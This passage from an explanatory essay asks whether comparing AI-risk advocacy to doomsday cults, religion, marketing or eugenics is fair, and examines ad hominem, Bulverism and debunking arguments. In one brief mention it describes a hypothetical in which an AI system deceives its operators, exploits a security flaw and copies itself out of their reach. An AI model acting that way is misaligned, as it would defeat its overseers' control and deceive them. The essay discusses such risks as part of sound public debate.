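# Are comparisons between AI-risk advocacy and other moral movements fair?

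## What does likening AI-risk advocacy to another movement claim?

AI-risk advocacy is public argument and campaigning by people who think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Writers on every side compare it to something more familiar, such as doomsday cults, the climate movement, the Luddites who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, or the abolitionists. Some of these comparisons are insulting and others are flattering. In each case, the writer asks readers to assume that AI-risk advocacy shares something with the familiar example, but seldom says what.

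Shyam Sankar's use of the cult label in September 2026 is typical in this respect. Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, an American company that builds data-analysis and AI software for the military, intelligence agencies and businesses. In a Fox News interview reported by the conservative news site Townhall (2026), he said that effective altruism was the dominant culture of Silicon Valley's AI laboratories, and called it "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members have gone into AI safety. Sankar said the group had prophesied humanity's end since the early 2000s and that its prophecies had "no rooting in a technical reality".

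Someone who likens AI-risk advocates to a doomsday cult may want listeners to infer that the advocates' predictions will fail, as doomsday cults' predictions have so far. The comparison could also suggest that the advocates believe for comfort and would do so whatever the evidence, or that they form a closed group that punishes doubt. Or it may suggest only that Washington should not legislate on their say-so, which is the conclusion Townhall's writer drew. These are separate claims, and how closed or devout a group is does not settle whether it is right about AI.

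The writer also introduced the remark as a verdict on "the emerging anti-AI movement", although Sankar's quoted words are about effective altruists inside the laboratories. People who warn about AI risk are a more varied group.

### Who the advocates are

Many AI-risk advocates work, or recently worked, at the companies that build the systems. A news report on Sankar's case against the warnings, The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, lists three who had just left. Jacob Coxon, a software engineer, resigned from Anthropic and told interviewers that the technology's builders sincerely think it may wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Bilal Chughtai resigned from Google DeepMind, where he worked on safety, and wrote that humanity might be running out of time. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He saw a serious risk that current systems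 do not pursue their makers' intentions reliably enough to safely help build their successors.

Company heads have joined in, in milder terms. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged firms to pace their development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would welcome consistent federal safety requirements. Earlier, in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI firms had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which makes it hard to treat the September resignations as the gesture of a few eccentrics. (Amodei's essay of September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is a different document.)

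Outside the firms, the best-known advocates are two computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, however, finds the extinction scenarios implausible. Hinton also worries about more than extinction. A French article on Sankar, *Le directeur technique de Palantir affirme que le catastrophisme autour de l'IA*, reports that Hinton expects mass unemployment and a growing gap between rich and poor.

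Among the protest groups, PauseAI campaigns for an international halt to the training of the most powerful models. Stop AI wants to end the attempt to build superhuman AI altogether, and its members have blocked entrances and gone to jail for it. The blog essay *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes activists who chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters and lived in homeless shelters after moving to Oakland for the cause.

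Wennerberg contrasts them with safety researchers, whose manner is very different. In a long and carefully qualified post, Buck Shlegeris, one such researcher, put at perhaps 20 per cent the chance that AI misalignment will have ended normal life for his readers within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, a company that builds AI, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Advocates also favour different remedies. Stop AI's members want a complete stop, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regards as unrealistic. It favours a slower, supervised route to superintelligence, reached around 2040. A comparison that fits protesters who chain themselves to an AI company's gate may therefore not fit researchers who work for the company.

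A phrase like "anti-AI movement" also covers some critics of AI who are not part of AI-risk advocacy. Opponents of data centres, for example, are mostly concerned with the one near them. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why these protesters and the extinction campaigners have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI companies' products and makes their more ordinary harms seem smaller.

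Other groups concentrate on harms that AI already causes. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that one such group, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that talk of superintelligence gets too much attention while highly capable models already need governing. Evidence about what motivates either of these camps is not evidence about the people who expect extinction.

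### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a disputed one, the target. Both have features A and B, and the source also has feature C, so the target probably has C too.

Suppose a woman's boots split within a year. She sees a new pair from the same maker, with the same glued sole, and expects it to split too. The maker and the glue are A and B, and the splitting is C. Her conclusion is only probable, and it depends on her assumption that the way this maker glues boots is linked to the way they fail. Both pairs are also brown, but that doesn't support her conclusion. If the new pair turns out to have a stitched sole, her inference weakens. Such a difference between source and target is called a disanalogy.

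The cult comparison has the same form. Doomsday cults fervently predict the end of the world, and so do some AI-risk advocates. The cults' predictions failed, so, the argument goes, the advocates' prediction will probably fail too. Whether this follows depends on whether fervour helps explain the failures or is incidental to them. If cult prophecies fail because the prophet can't explain how the catastrophe would come about, the comparison counts against an advocate who can't either, but much less against one who describes a mechanism that other people can check.

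### Four claims that a comparison can carry

Someone who likens one movement to another may be making a claim about motive (why people believe the warning), structure (how the group is organized or its argument is constructed), track record (how similar warnings turned out) or strategy (which tactics work). People tend to mix these claims in conversation, but only some of them bear on whether the warning is true.

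Sankar has described the motives he sees behind AI pessimism. The News International's *Will AI beat cancer?* reports that he cited Pascal's idea that every human heart has a God-shaped hole, and told CBS News that many of the people building AI had filled theirs with "the machine god of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work). La Razón's *Shyam Sankar, CTO de Palantir, dice que el pánico por la IA* reports that he told the columnist Ross Douthat much the same in 2025, and added that pessimism also raises money, because a firm that says its product will cause mass unemployment gives investors a reason to buy in.

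The two explanations differ on whether advocates are sincere. A person who fills a religious void with AI means what he says, while a person who wants to attract investors may not. Donald Trump's version is cruder. The Free Press Journal reports that he called the fears a hoax on a par with the claims of Russian interference in American elections, which implies that somebody made the fears up.

Even if one of these explanations is correct, nothing yet follows about whether AI is dangerous. A man who shouts "fire" because he enjoys alarms may still be right that the house is burning. Answering a claim by attacking the person who makes it is an ad hominem, and judging a claim true or false only by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Motive matters more when a listener has little to go on except the speaker's word, and that case needs its own tests.

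Sankar's argument has a further problem. International Business Times' *Palantir CTO Says AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking* reports that in the same CBS interview he mocked researchers who supposedly smoke to show their faith that AI will cure cancer, though he named none of them and offered no evidence. If the absence of God from people's lives produces both utopians and doomsayers, pointing to it cannot show that the doomsayers in particular are mistaken.

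Questioning a speaker's motives doesn't refute either side. International Business Times also notes that Palantir is a closely watched beneficiary of the AI boom, and the French article suggests that Sankar may be steering the debate to favour investment. That may well explain why he speaks, but it doesn't make AI any more dangerous. The French article's better objection is that he treats all unbelievers as one group and assumes without proof that religious people take a calmer view.

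Wennerberg is more careful about the boundary. He declines to judge whether the predictions are true and accepts that the researchers sincerely believe them, but suggests that they take an unacknowledged pleasure in the thought of a last battle. This guess about their psychology may be right or wrong, but it doesn't change the 10 per cent and 20 per cent figures.

Claims about structure should be separated into those about the group and those about its argument. The label "apocalypse cult" in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* comes from an academic who spent roughly a decade promoting longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. So the charge does not come only from industry, and an insider may know things about how a community treats its critics. Those things can be true and important without making the community's forecast wrong.

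Other structural claims concern the shape of the story. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) describes the techno-utopian promise that technology will repair a broken world, save the body from death and free the mind from matter. This sequence is familiar from sermons. Wennerberg finds something similar in the AI Futures Project's scenarios, where both the happy ending and the catastrophe lead to a final day on which humanity hands control to a machine. But such resemblances are easy to find. A story about an approaching asteroid would also have a doomed world and a technical rescue, and astronomers could still have measured the orbit correctly.

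A structural claim does bear on truth when it identifies a fault in the reasoning. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that the case for extinction risk contains no testable prediction, and so amounts to religious speculation. If the case is untestable, that badly weakens it, but calling it religious adds nothing, since it would be just as untestable if economists made it. The charge of untestability is also open to dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned of extinction for many years, describes a particular sequence in which a system deceives its operators, finds a security flaw and copies itself out of their reach. People can examine whether systems are able to take such steps.

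Sankar's "since the early 2000s" concerns track record, where a comparison can be real evidence. If nearly all warnings of the same kind have failed to come true, that is a reason to expect the next one to fail too, though it is hard to decide which warnings are of the same kind. But Sankar's remark shows only that the warning is old. He mentioned no predicted date that has passed. An undated prediction has not failed just because it is twenty years old, and someone who worried before the systems existed could equally claim foresight. The belief that Coxon reports, about the end of the decade, can at least be tested when that time comes. Shlegeris's figure is harder to refute, since a 20 per cent forecast implies an 80 per cent chance that the bad outcome will not happen.

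Some comparisons are claims about strategy, and these are the ones people most often mistake for evidence that AI is dangerous. Wennerberg discusses the conservative writer Gregory Conti, who wants to shut AI down, and remarks that under his plan AI would become like human cloning, something people do not do even if they can. Anyone who makes this comparison is claiming that a society can refuse a technology, contrary to the view that a full stop is unrealistic. Whether or not cloning is a good precedent, it is not evidence about whether advanced AI would kill anybody, because a campaign can win or lose regardless of whether the danger is real. The flattering comparison with abolition is often used in the same way. Abolitionists began as a small, unpopular minority and eventually won, which may encourage a small movement but does not show that it is right, since many small movements were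 mistaken.

### How often people make the religion comparison

Headlines give the impression that critics of AI-risk advocacy mostly call it a faith. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) provides a rough check on that impression by studying the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, covered 463 episodes recorded between 2018 and April 2025.

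They use one language model to split each transcript into single-topic pieces. Two other models independently reduce what the guest said to a conclusion and its supporting premises, including unstated ones, and another model compares the two results and produces a final version. The models also label each conclusion by topic and attitude (optimistic, neutral or pessimistic). Two human coders who checked a later round of these extractions reported no invented content.

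A September 2026 revision yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Of these, 209 concerned extinction (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral). The models then grouped the arguments by causal mechanism, with 38 distinct mechanisms on the optimistic side. One of these is the religion comparison, which rests on one argument by one speaker. By contrast, ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and eight that the danger lies in human misuse of a tool.

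The first premise of the one argument that likens AI-risk advocacy to religion is that people who predict doom, when asked how AI would cause it, make up a mechanism without evidence. The second is that this is the kind of error found in religious belief. The conclusion is that talk of doom resembles the birth of a new religion, and does harm once it controls regulation. The argument depends entirely on the first premise.

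The one-in-38 figure counts only arguments, and the insult is surely more common than that. Andreessen, for example, uses the phrase "religious speculation" in an argument about testability. The podcast's guests are also not a representative sample, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. About 88 per cent of them are men, and most of those who discuss AI risk are academics or technology executives. Guests who have two or three hours to talk may also reason more than guests on a news programme. The catalogue does support the narrower claim that informed critics given time to explain themselves rarely rest their case on the resemblance to religion.

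Optimists and pessimists about AI extinction risk argue mostly about the machines. Truong and colleagues paired optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, those that do not depend on any earlier one. In an average pair, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements were causal, 26 per cent were over forecasts and 11 per cent were over values. One pair was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled. LeCun compared AI safety to the jet engine, which engineers made reliable over decades, and Yampolskiy compared it to a perpetual-motion machine. The study's models classed this disagreement over analogies as derivative, because it follows from a prior disagreement about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for people to correct their mistakes.

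The optimists also made few claims about motive. One speaker attributed the warnings to the status anxiety of clever men, and two blamed a century of robot fiction. On the pessimists' side, six speakers drew on a similar argument from the catalogue, that people underrate the danger because they are complacent, and that researchers and institutions engage in wishful thinking, censor themselves or deny a risk they find unsettling. This argument doesn't answer LeCun's point about gradual progress, just as the claim about a God-shaped hole doesn't answer Hinton.

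## When is a claim about motive relevant, and when is it only an attack on the person?

In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, invented a five-year-old boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. "Oh you say that because you are a man," his mother replies, and the boy concludes that he never needs to refute anybody. Lewis used the name Bulverism for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly.

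Lewis also describes a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. A friend who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sums, because studying the man's character would reveal nothing about the balance. If the sums are right, the man's wishes are irrelevant. If the friend finds a mistake, those wishes may help explain it.

Bulverism assumes that a belief is false and explains it by the believer's motives. It fails as a refutation because whether the belief is false is the question in dispute. The believer could have the same motives if the belief were true, just as someone who wants to be rich may actually be rich. Either side of any dispute can also use this argument against the other.

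Guilt by association is the argument that because a disreputable group believes a claim, the claim is false, or at least that anyone else who believes it shares the group's faults. Neither conclusion follows. Doctors in Nazi Germany campaigned against smoking and were right that it causes lung cancer, and a doctor who says so today is not therefore a Nazi. People come to the same belief for different reasons, so the association matters only if the person adopted the belief from the group without examining it and the group is a poor judge of such things. A critic has to show both.

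### When the speaker's word is the evidence

Lewis's advice assumes that somebody can check the sums. Most readers cannot test an unreleased AI model or follow a dispute about how training shapes its aims, so in practice they decide whom to believe. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines how people reason from the premise that a speaker is biased on some question to the conclusion that they should put less confidence in what he reports about it. The premise does not entitle them to conclude that he is wrong.

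Ballantyne borrows an example from another philosopher, David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You may now discount his opinion because parents are poor judges of their own children's playing, and that reason doesn't depend on how sure you are that Kirsten played better.

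Someone might reason that he is right about Kirsten, so the other man must be wrong, and that since the man is neither ignorant nor stupid, he must be biased. Ballantyne calls this dogmatic dismissal. It is an explicit form of Bulverism, and if this reasoning were sound, nobody would ever have to change his mind in an argument.

Even fatherhood may not be enough to justify a charge of bias. If Aksel's father judged such contests for a living and had special training in setting favouritism aside, you would no longer have good reason to call him biased. So a critic who alleges bias needs evidence that the influence tends to distort this kind of judgment and that it affects this speaker, and must not know of anything that offsets it.

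The September 2026 resignations raised this problem of trust. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings came from, and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. It's a fair complaint. If a broadcaster asks viewers to accept a risk above 10 per cent because Hubinger works at Anthropic, it's reasonable to ask about Hubinger's job, experience and employer.

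If Hubinger gives an argument rather than relying on authority, a critic has to answer the argument. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes how personal abuse can look reasonable by imitating a legitimate challenge to someone's authority, even when the person attacked never relied on it.

A job at an AI company is an awkward reason to dismiss someone's testimony, because the job may inform them as well as bias them. The philosopher White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory is both a cause of his belief and his reason for it. Likewise, "You only think that because you spent three years in a laboratory" is meant as a criticism, but it may describe the person's evidence.

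Even when every witness is honest, an audience can also be misled if someone with an interest in the outcome chose the witnesses. Ballantyne notes that a sensible juror knows a lawyer will look for experts who favour her side, and may discount their testimony without thinking any of them biased. AI companies choose which of their internal tests to publish. News programmes interview the researcher who resigned in alarm, while colleagues who are not alarmed have no resignation to attract coverage. The remedy is to ask what evidence and which people were left out. For instance, readers can infer little about what most employees think from the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" until they know how many declined to sign.

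Accusations about motive do persuade people. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) asked 439 students at five American colleges to rate scientific claims on a six-point scale, from strongly in favour to strongly opposed. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone, while others came with a sentence attacking the research (for example, that it had no control group) or the researcher (for example, that the manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for over eight years).

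On average, a flaw in the research lowered support for a claim by 0.63 points, and a conflict of interest lowered it by 0.59. In standard deviations, the usual unit for effect sizes, these drops were 0.44 and 0.41. Fabricated data in the study itself had an effect of 0.51, and fabricated data in an earlier paper 0.58. Barnes and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among these four effects. Neither a degree from a weak university (0.05) nor a reputation for sloppiness had a significant effect. They ran a second experiment with 199 adults and concluded from both that alleging a conflict of interest may sway people as much as alleging fraud.

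The students weren't necessarily being unreasonable. Barnes and colleagues chose unfamiliar or invented topics, so the students had little to go on except the researcher's word, and motive matters in that situation. It is more worrying that, on average, attacking the researcher's motive did about as much damage as attacking the study's method. Without a control group, the foot-powder study can hardly support its claim, but a paid consultant may have run an excellent study. If people treat AI in the same way, a remark that the companies talk up danger for money could hurt the warning as much as a real flaw in the argument for it.

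### The debunking argument, step by step

A critic may go further and say that advocates would hold their belief whether or not it was true. This is a debunking argument, in which the critic challenges how a belief was formed and therefore whether the believer is justified in holding it.

The standard example is the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard, more or less because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of their meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Harvard philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him.

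The philosopher Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses Cohen's case to ask when such a discovery should shake a belief. She calls an influence irrelevant if it has affected someone's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Applied to AI, a debunking argument that meets her standard would run as follows:

1. Some factor, such as an employer or a circle of friends, has influenced a person's belief that advanced AI could cause extinction.
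2. That factor has no bearing on whether advanced AI could cause extinction.
3. There is good reason to think that the influence has led the person into error, and this reason does not depend on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it.
4. People who have such a reason should adjust their confidence accordingly, as far as they can.
5. So the person should be less confident that advanced AI could cause extinction.

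The first two premises are easy to establish, because irrelevant factors influence every belief. Finding an independent reason to expect error is hard.

Vavova gives an example of such a reason. A woman takes part in an experiment, reads data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people, and leaves convinced that it works. The experimenters later write to say that hidden cues in a video had pushed half the participants towards a particular reading of the data. They can't tell her which half she was in.

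She cannot reply that pet therapy does work, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been in the other half by luck. She has learned that there is a 50 per cent chance she misread the data, so she should be less sure. The experimenter knows that she, like anyone, might also have been primed at some point, but she has no reason to think it likely, so she can keep her earlier belief.

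By this standard, Cohen should worry. He thought the two universities were equally good, but their students left with opposite answers, and nothing apart from the disputed answer suggested that Harvard's students were the ones in error. If he had known that W. V. Quine at Harvard was a captivating teacher and A. J. Ayer at Oxford a dull one, he could have relaxed, because Harvard's students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher uncritically.

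Suppose a young researcher learned to fear AI among safety researchers in Berkeley, and knows she would have dismissed that fear if she had trained under LeCun. If she thinks both groups are equally good at judging the question, she is in Cohen's position. So is a student of LeCun's who thinks the same and knows he would have feared AI if he had trained in Berkeley.

Ronald Dworkin objected that the origin of a belief doesn't matter if the reasons for it are good, and that a person whose upbringing led him to the truth can count himself lucky. Vavova answers that on this view a man could keep believing that Portland is the capital of Maine after learning that a hypnotist had put the idea in his head.

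Another objection is that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one view, so discovering that one might have believed otherwise is not a problem. This objection has some force for AI, because the evidence about future systems is thin enough that sensible people can read it differently. But Vavova points out that people can fall short of their own standards, for instance through wishful thinking or poor memory, and learning what influenced their beliefs can reveal that they have.

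White doubts that a belief's origins give us any further reason to question it. He argues that Cohen is really troubled because intelligent people disagree with him. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed an entire population, no one would dissent, but people would still have cause for concern once they found out. She seems right, but White's point often applies in practice. An onlooker who knows that Hinton and LeCun disagree about extinction can take that as a reason for caution without any theory of either man's motives.

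Another worry is that an argument from bias would discredit every belief. According to Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), everyone is biased all the time. The blog's author, who describes himself as a well-off straight white man, observes that people could accuse him of a conservative bias on that ground.

Vavova avoids this result by not requiring people to prove their own reliability before they believe anything, which nobody could do. They need to revise their beliefs only when they have reason to think they have gone wrong. You can ignore a friend's remark that you might be a brain in a vat, but not her confession that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in one.

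The burden of proof therefore falls on the person who makes the accusation, and naming something that might have biased the advocates isn't enough to meet it. Even a successful debunking argument doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because someone without that bias may believe the same thing for good reasons.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described an odd alliance behind laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they left no legal competition on Sundays.

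Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely fear what AI will do, and the bootleggers as executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source competitors. He also counted people who are paid through salaries or grants to warn about AI as bootleggers.

Yandle was explaining why Sunday closing laws get passed. A bootlegger's support for them does not make the Baptist wrong that drink ruins families. The idea is still useful for judging a particular rule. If only the richest companies could afford a proposed licence to train AI models, legislators should ask who supports the proposal and why, even if AI is as dangerous as sincere advocates think.

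The bootlegger account of why people warn about AI predicts that self-interested executives will ask for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, and lose interest in rules that would stop their own work. Altman's willingness to accept consistent federal safety requirements fits this prediction, but a sincere executive might well say the same thing.

The bootlegger motive does not fit PauseAI or Stop AI, whose demands would shut down the business that the rules are supposed to protect. It also does not fit the protesters whom Wennerberg found living in homeless shelters. Andreessen can count all of these people as Baptists, but then he has conceded that they are sincere and has to answer their arguments. Elsewhere in the essay he tries to do so, arguing that AI is code which people build and control, so it is a category error to expect it to form a wish to kill them. Whether he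 is right about that doesn't depend on anyone's income.

His point about salaries is weaker. Hubinger's pay comes from Anthropic, whose business could suffer badly if governments acted on his estimate. Engels left Google DeepMind to join METR, an evaluator. A critic could say that METR needs a danger to evaluate, but that would explain why he might stay worried there, not why he left.

### Doom as marketing

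The simplest marketing charge is that AI companies talk about the end of the world because a product powerful enough to cause it sounds worth buying. Marx has made a similar claim about products, and Sankar about investors. Two articles from October 2026 make related but more elaborate charges.

Ball argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. In his view, it has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and talk of danger makes them seem more brilliant. He thinks the myth has been so successful that the companies now seem to believe it. In *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, an essay for the Reactionary Politics Research Network, Wallens (2026) accepts that individual motives may vary but holds that the warnings conceal the industry's reactionary political aims. She asks why companies that expect extinction do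 not shut their systems down.

If warnings of AI doom were marketing, we would expect them to come mainly from people with AI to sell, to cluster around product launches and funding rounds, and to stop once the people making them no longer gain from them. A patient researcher could check the timing.

The evidence counts against the other predictions, and some of it comes from Ball himself. He notes that the warnings are old, and mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Neither man was selling an AI system. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the danger. Coxon accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", which is unlikely to help either company sell its products. People who resign may still gain attention, a book contract or a better job, so leaving does not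 prove that they are disinterested, but none of those gains increases sales for the firm they left.

The charge that people warn about AI out of commercial interest fits company heads best, some of whom may find that some fear helps their business. Even in their case, the charge needs more support than it usually gets, because commercial interest so often gives people a reason to play a danger down, as scientists funded by the oil industry do in one of Ballantyne's examples.

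If the companies do now believe the myth, Ball is offering a debunking argument rather than accusing them of lying, and he needs to give a reason to think that insiders would believe in the danger even if there were none. Vanity might be one, since men who consider themselves geniuses may exaggerate the power of what they have made. But they may equally exaggerate their ability to control it, so vanity alone is not a reason to expect them to be afraid.

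If Ball is right about motive, the people with the best claim to have invented the technology should be especially afraid of it. Of the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Hinton and Bengio are afraid and LeCun is not. Ball might count two out of three as support, but three people are too few to settle the question.

Wallens's question about shutting down deserves an answer, because conduct is evidence of sincerity. Someone who says a bridge is about to collapse but drives across it every morning invites doubt. The companies can reply that if one of them stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. That reply is convenient but not absurd, and Amodei's appeal for the whole industry to slow down is at least consistent with it. The question applies only to the companies, though, because the campaigners outside their gates are asking for the shutdown that Wallens says a sincere believer would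 carry out.

She also says that the experts cannot explain how machines would bring about extinction. If true, this would be a serious objection whatever the experts' motives. But Yudkowsky, for one, has offered an explanation, and a critic would need to say what is wrong with it.

### The eugenics genealogy

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published an influential account of where the movement's ideas come from. They group seven overlapping outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL. The first is transhumanism, which aims to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are variants of it. The other three are rationalism (a movement devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism.

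Wallens, who relies heavily on their work, reports their conclusion that these beliefs are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. On this account, transhumanists share the eugenicists' aim of improving humanity but want to do it with machines rather than by controlling who has children.

Even if the history is entirely correct, rejecting the extinction warning because some of its proponents have eugenicists among their intellectual ancestors is the genetic fallacy, and partly guilt by association. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also gave statistics the idea of correlation, and researchers who abhor his politics still calculate correlations.

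A debunking argument would have to show that the inheritance from eugenics leads people to expect extinction whether or not it is likely. That is difficult because eugenics is supposed to have passed on values, in particular an idea of which human beings are worth having. Those values are only distantly related to a forecast about whether an AI system will deceive its operators.

Wallens adds that longtermist reasoning lets supporters of AI excuse the harm it does now for the sake of a future utopia. If so, longtermist reasoning underlies both the eagerness to build AI and the fear of it, so it cannot explain why a given person is eager rather than afraid. It also does little to explain the views of Hinton, who spent his career on neural networks.

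The genealogy is more relevant when an advocate makes claims about value. Some longtermists argue that injustices today matter little compared with the enormous number of people who might live in the future. A reader who knows that earlier plans to improve humanity led to forced sterilization has good reason to ask who would make such a trade and who would be harmed by it. Knowing the history helps the reader decide what to check, but the reader still has to examine today's argument itself to find out whether it repeats the old mistake.

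### The interests of those who dismiss the risk

Andreessen co-founded a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies, and Sankar's employer sells AI software. If people paid to warn about AI deserve less trust for that reason, then so do people who would lose money if governments took the warning seriously.

This claim can also be stated as a prediction that the people who dismiss the danger will mostly be people who profit from AI. That fits Andreessen and Sankar, but not Ball or Marx, who reject the extinction story and also attack the industry. Nor does it answer Andreessen's point about category errors. An advocate who responds to that point by mentioning Andreessen's investments is questioning his motives instead of answering his argument, as Andreessen did with the safety researchers.

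It is hard to tell whether alarm or reassurance better serves company heads' interests. Sankar thinks that alarm attracts investors, while reassurance may keep regulators away, so an executive might gain from either, depending on the audience. If the executive would make the same claim whether or not it was true, the statement is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of one) and should not change listeners' opinions.

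A statement is more credible when the speaker loses something by making it. Hinton's departure from Google is one example. Another would be a venture capitalist who called for a halt to projects he had funded, or a well-known campaigner who lost his following after announcing that he had been too pessimistic.

### Why moral campaigners annoy people

Some of the hostility towards AI-risk advocates may have little to do with AI. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2011), the psychologists Minson and Monin studied what meat-eaters think of vegetarians, who are often mocked despite being fairly harmless. Minson and Monin suspected that people disparage a moral minority because they expect its members to look down on them.

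In their first study, 47 meat-eating students wrote down three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Forty-seven per cent of them wrote at least one negative word, usually about character ("self-righteous", "annoying") and seldom about physique. The students rated vegetarians slightly more moral than meat-eaters, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, but expected vegetarians to put the gap at 2.89 points. Students who expected a larger gap tended to write more negative words. The correlation was fairly strong (−0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1), but it can't show which caused which.

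The second study was an experiment with 255 meat-eating students. One group first considered how vegetarians would judge the morality of meat-eaters like themselves, then rated vegetarians on ten traits. The other group gave the ratings first. Average disparagement was 3.79 out of 7 among students who considered this judgment first and 3.62 among the rest. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a third of a standard deviation when calculated from the published figures.

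Minson and Monin also found, unexpectedly, that the students who had thought about being judged were harsher on vegetarians but afterwards defended meat-eating slightly less (4.92 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale). The gap became statistically significant only after adjusting for how each student had rated vegetarians. One interpretation they offer is that insulting vegetarians had already dealt with the threat, so these students felt less need to defend their diet.

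This might carry over to AI risk. A campaigner who says that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives passes judgment on the people who work for them, invest in them or just use what they make. Some of those people will resent it, and they may show it by calling the campaigner a cultist. But Minson and Monin studied students and vegetarians, the effect they produced was modest, and their results don't show whether vegetarians are right about meat.

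An advocate who uses the research to dismiss critics is therefore a Bulverist too, explaining why they are wrong without first showing that they are. The warnings may well make LeCun feel accused, but only evidence about the engineering can show whether he is right that engineers will have time to correct their mistakes.

People apply this rule unevenly. Experiments in *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* suggest that when a scientific explanation attributes a belief to abnormal mental functioning, people become more sceptical of the explanation if they hold the belief themselves, and less sceptical if the other side holds it.

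## Can resemblance to failed predictions count as evidence?

In January 2010 a writer using the name taw posted a short argument on a forum popular with rationalists. Many of them expected a Singularity, in which machines would improve themselves until they far surpassed humans. taw grouped this expectation with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and claimed that such beliefs had a success rate of 0 per cent. taw said the same of beliefs in almost omnipotent beings and of promises of very long life, among which taw included cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). taw challenged anyone who still expected a Singularity to find a class of past cases in which such expectations did well.

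A reference class is a set of past cases used in this way, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurs within it. A forecaster who takes an outside view works from the base rate and ignores the details of the case at hand. One who takes an inside view reasons from those details, such as how engineers train an AI system.

Unlike a remark about God-shaped holes, taw's argument is about whether the prediction will come true. If it is sound, people should worry less about AI, whatever anyone's motives. But taw hadn't counted the cases, and the claim that no such prediction has come true is open to challenge. Farming and the Industrial Revolution each brought what deserves to be called a new world. Because the class consists of beliefs, not events, they count as counterexamples only if somebody predicted them, but some early industrialists probably had a fair idea of what their machines would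 do.

### Homework and Christmas shopping

The outside view became respected for its success on modest problems. In one experiment, people who described exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only estimated a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day early. They said they had finished similar work one day early in the past, so they would have made a better prediction from that experience than from their plans.

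Yudkowsky accepted these results in his reply to taw and asked why the method works. The same habits shape a student's last three essays and the next one in much the same way, so a forecaster can use the earlier essays to predict the next without knowing what those habits are. Yudkowsky compared the forecast to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls.

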